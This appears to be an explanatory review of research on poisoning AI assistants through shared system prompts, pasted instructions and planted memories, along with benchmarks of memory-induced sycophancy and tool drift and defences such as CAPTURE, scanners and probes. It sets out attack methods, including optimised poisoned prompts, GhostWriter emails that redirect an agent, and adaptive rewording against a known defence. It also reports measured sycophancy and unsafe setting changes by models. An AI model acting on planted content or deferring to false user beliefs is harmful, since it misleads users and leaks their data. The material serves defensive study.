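Developers and users also download ready-made system prompts from marketplaces such as FlowGPT, usually to give an assistant a role like history tutor. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) built prompts that make an assistant perform such a role properly but mislead users on one chosen question. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, published the peer-reviewed study in July 2026.

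The attacker needs only paid access to the target model. A language model proposes versions of the prompt, and each version gets a score:

S = B − (1 − A)

B is the share of ordinary questions that the assistant answers correctly, and A is the share of target questions to which it gives the attacker's answer. A prompt with B = 0.9 and A = 0.7 scores 0.6, a benign prompt with B = 0.9 and A = 0 scores −0.1, and a prompt with B = 0.1 and A = 1 scores 0.1. A second stage changes single words in the best prompt, sometimes by adding spelling mistakes, and keeps the changes that improve it. The search costs about $2 per target.

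Pham and Le tuned each prompt on 10 phrasings of the target question and 20 ordinary questions, then tested it on 100 new phrasings and 1,000 new ordinary questions. They measured accuracy with F1, a word-overlap score. On GPT-4o-mini, replacing a handwritten prompt with the poisoned one cut F1 on the target questions from 99 to 52 out of 100 and raised it slightly on ordinary questions, from 68 to 71. On GPT-3.5, F1 fell from 99.6 to 69 on the target questions and from 69 to 61 on ordinary ones.

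The attack was much less well disguised on some other models. With Llama 2 13B, F1 on ordinary questions fell from 85 to 67, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "minimal degradation". Pham and Le tried larger sets of ordinary questions, but this didn't help. They conclude that changing a model's answers about one subject unavoidably affects its answers about related ones.

Making an assistant give one particular wrong answer, as a supplier needs to, is also harder than just making it wrong. Pham and Le tested this with questions about common misconceptions, politics and health. When the models answered freely, F1 against the attacker's chosen answer was 84 for GPT-3.5 but only 52.5 for GPT-4o-mini. Because of the cost, they tried only ten target questions on each of these two models. The other models were small open ones, including Llama 2, and every test was a single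 question and answer.

A custom assistant shared through a link, or an instruction file that travels with a software project, would give an attacker much the same opportunity, because everyone who adopts the text also gets the planted line. This access is far more realistic than in Guo and Cai's experiment, since anyone can upload a prompt, but the attacker has to attract users and can't choose who they are. An insider at xAI, by contrast, reached everyone who was using the bot on X that morning.

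### Pasted instructions

The supplier could also write a guide to getting better business advice from an assistant, and end it with a block of text for readers to paste into their custom instructions. Most of the block might be sensible, but one line would tell the assistant to prefer his products.

This method needs even less access than the summary buttons that Microsoft counted, because the supplier doesn't have to know how any assistant handles links. It also bypasses the memory writer, because Marta saves the line herself. But the supplier has to show her his words before she saves them, and she can find them in her settings afterwards.

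It is unclear whether Marta would notice, because Pham and Le did not test whether people can spot their poisoned prompts. Many of those prompts contain spelling mistakes, which might make a careful reader suspicious, but they found that honest prompts often do too. A pasted line about card readers wouldn't need any spelling mistakes. If Marta had copied thirty lines of advice from a site she liked, she could mistake a preference for one brand for the writer's honest opinion.

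## Measurements of memory bias without an attacker

A memory can bias an answer even when it is true and the user supplied it. If Marta's assistant recommends a card reader for a bad reason, a supplier may have planted that reason, or Marta may have said it about something else. Suppose, using invented figures, that genuine memories distort 5 percent of an assistant's answers and planted ones distort 0.1 percent. Only one distorted answer in 51 would then come from an attack, so anyone looking for poisoning needs to know how often genuine memories distort answers.

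### PersistBench

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this error with 500 test cases. (*Hidden in Memory*, the work on planted memories, is a separate study whose first author is also named Pulipaka.) Each case pairs a question with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. The model receives all the memories in its system prompt, so the test bypasses the memory writer and retrieval.

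Two hundred cases test for cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one area of the user's life affects an answer about another. Another 200 test for memory-induced sycophancy, where the answer shifts towards a stored belief although the question calls for a neutral or factual reply. In the last 100 cases, the memories are useful and the model fails if it leaves any of them out, so a model that ignored every memory would do badly on these.

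One type of leakage is applying the user's own traits to someone else. For example, Marta might ask how her cousin, a nurse, should treat back pain, and the assistant might advise the cousin to spend less time at the ovens. Models failed 45 percent of such cases on average. A common type of sycophancy is deferring to the user's claimed expertise. For example, Marta's memory bank might record that she has baked for twenty years and is sure that wheat sourdough is safe for people with coeliac disease. When she later asks whether it is safe, the assistant might agree. Models failed 92 percent of these cases on average.

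Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53 percent for leakage, about 98 percent for sycophancy and 16.5 percent for useful memories. The table covers the eight proprietary models and two open ones:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
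| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |

The other eight models leaked in 33.5 to 76 percent of cases and were sycophantic in 94 to 99.5 percent. All 18 date from 2025 or earlier.

These rates are far higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because the cases are deliberately hard. One language model wrote variations of each case, another scored how badly three target models handled them, and the search kept the variations that caused the worst failures. Human reviewers then discarded cases that seemed unnatural.

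The scoring rule raises the rates further, because the model answers each leakage or sycophancy case three times and fails the case if any answer is bad. For a model with the median leakage rate of 53 percent, the share of individual answers that fail could be anywhere from 22 percent, if every case carries the same risk (1 − 0.78³ = 0.53), to 53 percent, if the same cases fail every time.

The memories cause the failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memory lists between cases, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Removing the memories also reduced sycophancy substantially. A language model did the scoring, and its score matched the median human score in only 56 percent of 50 sampled leakage cases. But its ranking of eight models agreed closely with a human ranking, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

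Leakage is also not simply a side effect of using memory well. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked in 18 percent of cases and missed useful memories in only 2 percent, while Llama 3.3 leaked about as often but missed useful memories in more than half.

### Corrections that memory leaves out

PersistBench starts from a finished list of memories. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the company Writer, 2026) also tests how the list is created. In its benchmark, MIST, a simulated user expresses a misconception in a short conversation with an assistant, and the model later answers a multiple-choice question on the subject. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without any context but answers in line with the user's misconception when given the earlier conversation or memories drawn from it.

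For GPT-5.2, the rates were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral questions come from a dataset of everyday dilemmas on which people largely agree, so differences of opinion alone do not explain the model's answers.

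Most of the damage happens when the memory system extracts short facts from the conversation, because it keeps the user's claim and often drops the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 44 percent after a conversation with a supportive assistant and 42 percent after one with a critical assistant, so the criticism alone had almost no effect. When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 7 percent. In the sourdough example, the damage would be much smaller if Marta replied "you're right" than if she just closed the window.

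GPT-5.2 failed 59 percent of the sycophancy cases in PersistBench but under 4 percent of the science questions in MIST. Bensal and colleagues did not search for questions that provoke failure when they built MIST, and each of its questions has one correct option. The error rate without an attacker therefore depends heavily on the question. Advice on card readers has no answer key, so neither figure applies to it.

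*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on five tasks, which range from ignoring a memory on a factual question to using one for a recommendation. In one example, the stored memory is that the user was taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. When the user later asks a neutral question about this, the assistant may treat the memory as evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 74 percent of factual questions correctly without memory and 56 to 63 percent with a memory system. For the small model Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 49 percent to between 26 and 36 percent.

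Giving the models the full past dialogue instead of extracted memories also lowered their accuracy, but GPT-5.2 handled full conversations well in MIST. GPT-5.2 may be a stronger model. The MIST conversations often include the assistant's objections too, which give the model a reason to doubt the user.

With Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, 61 to 62 percent of Qwen3-8B's errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, so better retrieval would not solve the problem. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered DeepSeek's average score by 10 to 28 points.

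Accurate memories can still make an assistant's answers worse. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected cases in which every retrieved memory was correct and relevant. Adding the memories still lowered accuracy from 96 to 77 percent. In their example, the user is a cardiologist. An assistant can reasonably use this fact to explain a guideline in technical terms, but not to favour the treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results support another. A filter that checks only whether memories are true would miss this error.

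### Tool drift

Memories can also change what an assistant does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents personal memories and then work tasks that required a tool. In one scenario, the memories describe someone who skims novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The agent may set "validation_mode" to "quick" instead of "comprehensive", although how someone reads novels has no bearing on how carefully to check a catalogue.

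Tool drift can happen even when the memory is accurate and up to date, because the model applies it in the wrong place.

The 105 scenarios cover seven fields of work, including healthcare, finance and law, and five traits: impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. Each model ran every scenario five times with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that reflect the trait. The neutral memories match the biased ones in length and style. The measure is:

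r = |D| / |P*|

Δ = r_b − r_n

P* is the set of settings that matter for safety, security, performance or regulation. D contains those whose values are worse than they would be without memory, and r is the degradation rate. The subscripts b and n stand for biased and neutral memories. If a scenario has four settings in P*, and the biased memories worsen two while the neutral ones worsen none, Δ is 0.5.

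Averaged over the scenarios, r_n ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across the eight models, and r_b ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. Δ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78, and was 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and 0.74 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule-based program scored the settings, which avoids the uncertainty of using a language model as judge.

These are again worst cases. Dabas and colleagues had a language model revise each scenario over four attempts to increase the drift in GPT-5.2, and they say the results measure susceptibility, not how often drift happens. The memories could also share words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that no such words matched, Δ fell to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.18 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 figure is much lower than the headline results but still well above zero.

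An analysis of Llama 3.3 70B suggests that this happens because, at least in this model, a memory about novels acts partly like an instruction to hurry. The researchers instructed the model to be, for example, impatient, then gave it the opposite instruction, and recorded its activations (the numbers inside the network) just before it chose a setting. The difference between the average activations under the two instructions gives a direction for impatience. Personal memories about impatience shifted the activations in the same direction. Reversing this shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 calls that had drifted.

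Memory systems can strengthen the effect. Mem0 and two other systems often removed the personal context when they stored a preference, which turned a habit from private life into a general rule.

A scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608, or 10 percent, as having vulnerable settings. The researchers produced drift in 42 of 50 sampled tools that were flagged and 3 of 50 that were not. In one case, the model changed a code project subject to US health privacy law from private to public. The researchers worked with copies of the tool descriptions, so nothing was exposed.

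Dabas and colleagues point out that someone who can write to an agent's memory could exploit this without planting an explicit instruction. A sentence saying that the user likes to get things done fast looks harmless, and a filter for commands would probably let it through. But they did not test an attack in their experiments, where they supplied the memories as the user's own. An attacker would still have to get such a sentence stored and retrieved.

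### Accumulation over time

Errors might grow over weeks of use as an assistant adds memories and rewrites old ones. The benchmarks above provide only indirect evidence of this because they test a fixed memory list or a simulated history instead of following a real user. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) comes closer by testing whether an agent saves a user's claim in its lasting memory, user profile or skills, where it could affect later sessions.

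The bias does not seem to build up within a single conversation. When Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of the PersistBench questions at the end of longer conversations, the failure rates stayed close to those for the questions alone.

Repeated summarizing is a more likely source of growing error. Suppose each update of ChatGPT's summary of a user has a 5 percent chance of dropping a qualification such as "only while on holiday". After 20 updates, the chance that the qualification has been dropped is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). The 5 percent is invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that a later conversation restores the qualification.

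Bensal and colleagues tested summaries that were not repeatedly rewritten. Replacing Mem0's extracted facts with a summary that included the assistant's replies cut sycophancy on moral questions from 41 to 13 percent. Shorter summaries were not consistently worse than longer ones, so compression alone doesn't explain the bias. But the method cannot reconcile a new summary with older ones, and the researchers expect it to get worse as histories lengthen and stored claims contradict each other, though they did not test this.

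In one MemSyco-Bench task, the user's preference changes during the dialogue, and the assistant should follow the latest version. DeepSeek V4 Flash used the outdated preference 16 percent of the time with the full dialogue, 41 percent with the memory system Mem0 and 49 percent with another, LightMem. A third memory system, A-Mem, retrieved both versions in almost every case, but Qwen3-8B then chose correctly only 24 percent of the time.

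### Reducing the bias

The crudest remedy is to show the model fewer memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only memories with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the question, this eliminated leakage but also nearly all useful personalization.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every memory and changed only the layout. A language model sorts the memories under headings such as health, finance and employment, and the assistant receives the sorted list. In the best version, the sorting model can add new headings. Across seven models, this version reduced leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average and slightly improved the use of helpful memories. A fixed set of headings reduced leakage by 5.7 points and made the use of helpful memories slightly worse. Neither version reduced sycophancy much, which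 is unsurprising because putting a false belief under a heading doesn't correct it.

MemAdapter, published in October 2026, adds reasoning after retrieval without changing the stored memories. For each memory, the model generates several tasks in which the memory might come up and identifies what it could justify in each. It then determines what role the memory should play in the current task, writes the answer, and checks that a suitable source supports each major part. The cardiologist's profession could then affect the vocabulary of an answer but not the choice of treatment.

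The results on PersistBench are as follows, with lower figures better throughout:

| Method | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Headings, some added by the sorting model (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56% → 47% | 96.5% → about 95% | 23% → 21% |
| MemAdapter on five memory systems (Ning and colleagues) | 30–39% → 28–32.5% | 76.5–82% → 51–58.5% | 1–4% → 1–9% |

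The rows use different models, so only the change within each row is informative. MemAdapter reduced sycophancy by 21 to 31 points, much more than the headings did, but the model still failed in more than half of the cases. MemAdapter's gains on MemSyco-Bench were larger but are weaker evidence, because several people helped create both MemAdapter and that benchmark.

Ning and colleagues also tested the headings and found slightly more leakage with all five memory systems, whereas Hannoon and colleagues had found less with all seven models. The increases were 1 to 2.5 percentage points, or two to five cases out of 200, and came from a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They suggest that the benefit depends on the model or on how the system selects memories beforehand, but they don't refute the earlier result.

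The loss of personalization under MemAdapter also varied by memory system. The share of cases in which useful memories were missed rose from 3 to 9 percent with LightMem but fell from 4 to 1 percent with Mem0. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in these tests, accuracy on personalized requests in MemSyco-Bench fell by 4 to 9 points with three of the five memory systems and rose by 1 to 3 points with the other two. Overall accuracy improved with all five, but with simple similarity search it gained only 3 points, from 85 to 89 percent, while accuracy on personalized requests fell by 5 points.

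## Why a changed preference and a planted one are hard to tell apart

An assistant has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, a sentence appears in the model's input saying that the user now wants short summaries with no code. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives four possible explanations. The user may have moved into management. They may want brevity for short team meetings and depth for design reviews. They may have been sarcastic after a long answer. Or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a file that the assistant retrieved, hoping to make the assistant paste in unreviewed code.

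When a new sentence conflicts with a stored preference, the assistant should replace the old preference if the user has changed jobs, keep both preferences if they apply in different settings, and ignore the sentence if it was sarcastic or planted. But the sentence could be identical in all four cases.

Many systems use a fixed rule to decide which stated preferences to accept. Recency-based memory favours the newest statement, so it would quickly record that Marta now wants a fast card reader instead of low fees, but it would do so just as quickly if the statement came from a supplier of fast card readers. A source filter accepts only what arrives in the user's own messages, which blocks the supplier's web page but also blocks a real change that reaches the assistant through a shared document.

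### A limit on simple rules

Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for every rule that reads only two features of a new claim. One is recency, the time since anything last confirmed the preference that the claim contradicts. The other is the channel, which can be the user's messages, a tool, a retrieved document or a shared file. For any such rule, in the worst case:

planted claims accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

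Both terms on the left are shares between 0 and 1. δ is the smallest gap an attacker can leave between planted claims and genuine changes when the two are compared only by recency and channel. For each combination of recency and channel, there is a difference between the share of genuine changes that have it and the share of planted claims that do. The gap for one attacker is half the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs. It is 0 if every combination is equally common in both groups and 1 if the groups have no combination in common.

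Suppose recency doesn't help distinguish genuine changes from planted claims, and 90 percent of genuine changes arrive in the user's messages and 10 percent in documents. Suppose also that an attacker can get at most 70 percent of planted claims into the user's messages, with the other 30 percent in documents. The shares differ by 20 points in each channel, so δ is 0.2. A rule that trusts only the user's messages rejects 10 percent of genuine changes and accepts 70 percent of planted claims. These two error rates add up to 0.8, which equals 1 − δ.

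No other rule based on these two features can do better without rejecting more genuine changes. With δ = 0.2, the share of genuine changes a rule accepts can exceed the share of planted claims it accepts by at most 20 percentage points. In the worst case, a rule that rejects only 10 percent of genuine changes must therefore accept at least 70 percent of planted claims, and a rule that rejects half of genuine changes must still accept at least 30 percent.

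In the proof, the attacker sees the conversation with its timestamps and source labels, knows the whole defence including its trained weights, and chooses the wording, timing and channel of the attack. They can't see the stored memories, log in as the user or tamper with the user's answer to a question. The proof also assumes that the attack doesn't alter what genuine changes look like, and that a change is genuine only if the user expresses or confirms it.

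A supplier who publishes a web page knows much less than this. He can't see when Marta last mentioned fees, so he can't time his claim to look like a natural change of mind and would probably leave a wider gap than the best possible attacker. The limit also doesn't apply to rules that use anything beyond the two features.

Hossain and colleagues measured the gap for one simulated attacker, using 480 pairs of genuine and planted claims matched by topic, type of preference and position in the conversation. The gap was about 0.34, so the two error rates of any simple rule had to add up to at least 0.66. A source filter accepted 21 percent of the planted claims and rejected 46 percent of the genuine changes, and its total equalled the limit to four decimal places. Such an exact match is surprising because the filter ignores recency, yet to reach the limit it would have to make the best choice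 at every level of recency. Hossain and colleagues treat the result as a check on their software, not as evidence for their method. The measured gap also isn't an estimate of δ, since a better attacker might leave a smaller one.

### What the history adds

Two claims about a user's preference can have the same recency and channel but different histories. Suppose each arrives in a shared document 30 days after the user last confirmed the old preference. In one case the user has mentioned a new management job twice since then, and in the other nothing has changed. A rule based only on recency and channel would treat the two claims alike.

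For any given attacker, the best rule that reads the full history is at least as good as the best rule that reads only recency and channel. Hossain and colleagues prove that it is strictly better when the history makes some claims with the same recency and channel look more likely to be genuine and others more likely to be planted. They found signs of this in 12 of the 32 combinations they tested. A separate program that read whole histories correctly told genuine from planted claims 83.5 percent of the time. Allowing for sampling error, this accuracy implies a gap of at least 0.61 for this attacker, compared with about 0.34 for recency and channel alone.

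The guarantee holds only while the attacker's behaviour stays the same. An attacker who knows that the assistant reads the history can first plant supporting hints in it, such as a remark about a new job a week before the false preference.

### When asking pays

The assistant can also ask, "Do you want short answers from now on?" This gives it new information, so the limit on simple rules no longer applies. If κ is the cost of the interruption and ε is the chance that the answer misleads the assistant, Hossain and colleagues show that it should ask when

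chance of a wrong decision without asking > κ + ε

They estimated κ at 0.094 and ε at 0.08, for a total of 0.174. If an assistant considers a claim 60 percent likely to be genuine, accepting it carries a 40 percent chance of error, which is above that total, so the assistant should ask. At 95 percent, the chance of error is 5 percent, so it should accept. These figures are illustrative, because the researchers measured κ as a loss of usefulness, while the theorem counts wrong decisions. The proof also assumes that planted and genuine claims are equally common. If planted claims are rare, the assistant will less often be unsure enough to justify asking, unless a mistake would be very harmful.

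The argument also depends on the assistant receiving an honest answer. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't in *ASPI*. They removed one necessary detail from each office, messaging, travel or banking task so that the agent had to ask for it, then added an attacker's instruction to the reply that supplied it. Across 728 task-attack pairs, OpenAI's o3 carried out the attacker's instruction 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when the instruction arrived in ordinary tool results during a fully specified task. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2.2 to 35.7 percent.

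Sehwag and colleagues studied tasks rather than stored preferences, and they inserted the instructions into the replies, so their figures don't measure how often an attacker could do the same. A question that accepts only "yes" or "no" would leave less room for added text. But a bare "yes" was enough to trigger Rehberger's attack on Gemini, because the attacker's instruction was already in the conversation.

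### How CAPTURE decides

Hossain and colleagues' system, CAPTURE, combines the user's history, the source of each claim and occasional questions. A small language model first checks each message, document or tool result for a claim about the user's preferences. About seven in ten contain none. For the rest, it records the claim, whether it applies everywhere or only in one setting, and whether it sounds permanent.

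A second component, the gate, then chooses one of six actions. It can keep the existing preference, add a new one, limit an old one to a particular setting, replace it, quarantine the new claim or ask the user. In the opening example, the user wants brevity only for team meetings, so the old preference should be limited, not replaced. CAPTURE chose this action in 71 percent of such cases, compared with 4 percent for StateMem, a system that overwrites whatever a new claim contradicts.

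The memory has three layers, which fade at different speeds. The weight of an unconfirmed entry falls by a factor of exp(−γt), where t is the number of days since something last confirmed it:

| Layer | Example | γ per day | Weight left after nine days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Marta dislikes long contracts | 0.01 | 91% |
| Contextual | She wants brief answers about stock orders | 0.1 | 41% |
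| Transient | She is in a hurry today | 0.5 | 1% |

A learned factor adjusts these weights. Replacing an entry in the stable layer takes two messages from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session, and the gate must assign them high confidence. One planted sentence therefore can't replace a stable entry about Marta, but she may have to repeat herself when she really changes her mind.

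CAPTURE stores a quarantined claim where the assistant can't retrieve it. If supporting evidence appears within about 14 days, CAPTURE moves the claim into one of the three layers. Otherwise, it removes the claim. Of the poisoning attempts that CAPTURE blocked, 58 percent ended this way. The gate asks the user a question when its probabilities are spread too evenly over the six actions. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions.

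### The test on 480 episodes

No existing benchmark included both users whose preferences change and attacks, so Hossain and colleagues generated one with language models. The test portion has 480 episodes of 12 to 20 turns, five for each of 96 invented users. Of each user's five episodes, one has no change of preference, one has a genuine change, one has noise such as sarcasm and typos, one has poisoning, and in one the user's wishes conflict with a safety rule. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the assistant's answers.

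| System | Planted claims that steered an answer | Genuine changes followed | Noise stored as a preference | Planted claims that steered an answer, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-based memory | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | not tested |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 37.2% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 27.9% |
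| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 24.7% |

A poisoning attempt counted as successful only if the planted claim entered usable memory and then changed an answer. Recency-based memory followed the most genuine preference changes but was by far the easiest to poison. The source filter cut poisoning by more than half but missed about a quarter of the genuine changes. CAPTURE blocked more poisoning than the filter and followed nearly as many genuine changes as recency-based memory. The tests covered 192 poisoning attempts and 132 genuine changes, so recency-based memory's 2.2-point lead over CAPTURE amounts to about three changes.

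The transformer in the table is a more conventional neural network that learned from the same labelled examples as CAPTURE but used a single-layer memory. Its results were fairly close to CAPTURE's, so much of the improvement comes from training on labelled examples. CAPTURE's layered memory and the rest of its design account for the remaining 4.4-point difference in poisoning.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker generated 32 rewordings of each claim and used a copy of CAPTURE's released weights to find the one its gate was most likely to accept. This raised CAPTURE's poisoning rate from 11.5 to 24.7 percent. The source filter's rate was 22.1 percent, but the 2.6-point difference is not statistically significant (95 percent interval −1.9 to 7.2). CAPTURE's security advantage therefore depends largely on the attacker not having a copy of it. It still follows more genuine preference changes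 than the filter, 83.5 percent compared with 74.1.

CAPTURE also adds about 2.5 seconds to each turn, while the filter adds half a second. Hossain and colleagues report a delay of roughly 630 milliseconds in their introduction, but their detailed measurements show that this figure covers only the gate.

### When the user pastes the attacker's sentence

Suppose Marta copies three paragraphs from a supplier's guide into the chat and asks whether the advice is sound. One sentence in them is written in the first person and expresses a preference for long contracts. As with the summary buttons, the software labels all the pasted text as hers, so a filter that checks the source accepts it.

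In the test, pasted claims got past the filter and steered an answer 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for instructions hidden in outside material. A filter that rejects everything from outside should have stopped all of those instructions, so the version tested must have let some through. CAPTURE lowered the rate for pasted text to 17.5 percent because it could also compare the claim with the user's history. Pasted text still accounted for half of the attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE, and its success rate rose to 38.1 percent under adaptive attack.

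These figures change how to read the near-tie under adaptive attack. The attacker in that test could change only the wording, which doesn't affect the filter. An attacker trying to beat the filter would focus on text that users are likely to paste, where even an unoptimized claim succeeded 43.6 percent of the time. However, getting Marta to paste a paragraph is harder than getting her assistant to read a web page.

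Labeling passages instead of whole messages would be an improvement. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, took a step in this direction. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should by default treat quoted text in any message as information and not follow instructions in it. But people often paste text without quotation marks, and a false sentence about liking long contracts is information, not an instruction.

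Labels can also get lost after the assistant has read the text. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports that some coding agents summarize their long conversations in a format with no field for origin, so a note from a file looks the same as one from the user. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an attacker can gain undeserved trust for a claim through such a summary, through a trusted tool that repeats it, or through several planted items that seem to confirm one another. The last method could also get a claim out of quarantine if the system mistook the planted items for independent evidence.

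### When outside information is right

Distrusting outside sources lowers accuracy when they hold the correct answer. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this effect on a memory system called Aegis, using 120 questions about long chat histories. Adding three plainly worded false memories per question, about 1.2 percent of everything stored, cut accuracy from 85 to 30 percent.

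Aegis ranks memories by adding points for similarity to the question and points for a trusted source, so an untrusted memory can outrank a trusted one if it is similar enough. Under the default settings, an untrusted memory needed a similarity advantage of 0.175. The planted memories were worded like the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so source ranking made almost no difference, and accuracy under attack was 32 percent. When Karunanidhi gave the source more weight, the required advantage rose to 0.544 and accuracy under attack recovered to 47.5 percent.

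In a separate test with no attacker, the memories containing the correct answers came from an untrusted channel. The stronger setting kept all of them from reaching the model, so accuracy fell from 86 to 4 percent. If Marta's accountant had put her new budget in a shared file, an assistant with this setting would have kept using the old budget.

Karunanidhi works for the company that makes Aegis, but the results are not favorable to it. Most of the test questions were about facts rather than changed preferences, and the tests covered only two settings of one scoring formula. Karunanidhi argues for limiting how many untrusted memories can reach the model instead of lowering their scores, but has not built or tested this.

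### How real preferences change

People often change what they want without announcing it. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants linked six preferences to each event they had planned and rated them before and after it. Of 470 events, 17.5 percent led to a large shift in at least two of the six preferences.

Li and colleagues used these findings to simulate six-month conversations in which users mention a life event but not the preference it changed. All 25 models they tested chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

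This may give attackers an advantage, although HorizonBench contains no attacks. A genuine change often reaches the assistant as a remark about a new job, which the assistant may fail to interpret, while an attacker can state the false preference outright. Most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed were also ones the user had only hinted at. Making an assistant more responsive to hints would help these users, but an attacker could plant hints too.

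Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on an earlier version of HorizonBench without further training. It scored 78 percent on revising beliefs, compared with 79 percent for recency-based memory, and 72 percent on resolving contradictions, compared with 58 percent. They don't explain how they calculated these scores, but they can't have used the same measure as Li and colleagues, whose best model out of 25 reached only 52.8 percent.

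CAPTURE's main results come from synthetic data. The same program determined what happened in the training and test episodes, so the gate may have learned patterns specific to that program. Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by using new users, topics and attack wordings in the test, and a different language model to write it. They also had twelve outsiders write 240 attacks without seeing the system. On these attacks, CAPTURE's poisoning rate rose to 18.3 percent and the source filter's rose to 26.3 percent, so CAPTURE still had the lower rate.

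They also recruited 40 people, who each used a plain assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. The researchers later replayed these conversations to each memory system, with six planted claims added per person. Poisoning was 12 percent for CAPTURE (interval 7 to 18) and 15 percent for the source filter (interval 9 to 22). This 3-point gap is much smaller than the 8.5 points in the main test, and too small to establish that CAPTURE is safer with real histories.

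The replay also gave CAPTURE an advantage by answering each of its questions with the label the participant had already given that preference. Real users may misread a question or click "yes" to dismiss it. The participants never saw the planted claims, so the replay can't show whether they would have pasted one into the chat or noticed one in their memory list.

The paper is a September 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The proofs use standard statistics and are easier for others to check than the performance figures, which depend on the team's own data, attacks and versions of the rival systems. A stronger test would use real people's histories, let those people answer the assistant's questions themselves, and include attacks written by outsiders.

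## Tests of defences

CAPTURE operates when an assistant decides whether to save a claim. Developers can also add defences earlier, by screening what the assistant reads, or later, when it retrieves memories and writes an answer. If these defences fail, the user can still review the saved memories and delete the false one.

### Before the assistant reads

A scanner is a separate language model that reads each document first and removes any text meant to plant a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested scanners, and their best one, which used Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the hostile passage.

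They also trained probes, small classifiers that examine a model's activations as it reads. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUC above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. Probes are also hard to transfer to a different model. A simple method of matching the two models' activations gave an AUC of 0.48 to 0.54, close to chance, and a better method gave 0.74 to 0.85.

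Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is poisoned, and a probe catches 95 percent of poisoned documents but also flags 5 percent of clean ones. It would flag about 50 clean documents for every poisoned one.

The attack in these tests contains an instruction to save something, which a detector can look for. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied GhostWriter, an attack that doesn't need such an instruction. Their agent watches an office worker's inbox and calendar and routinely saves information from each message. If Marta's assistant worked this way, an attacker could send an email saying that her accountant had a new address. When she later asked the assistant to send the accounts, it would send them to the attacker.

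Torres and colleagues wrote 16 such scenarios, delivered them by email or calendar invitation, and ran each five times on five memory systems and four models. Each agent had already processed a simulated work week of 32 messages and events. The attacks aimed to corrupt information, leak private data, secretly copy messages to an outsider or make the agent exceed its authority. The planted content entered memory 98 percent of the time on average and changed the agent's behaviour about 60 percent of the time. ExpeL, a system that stores past actions as examples instead of facts, was the hardest to steer, with behaviour changing 28 to 63 percent of the time.

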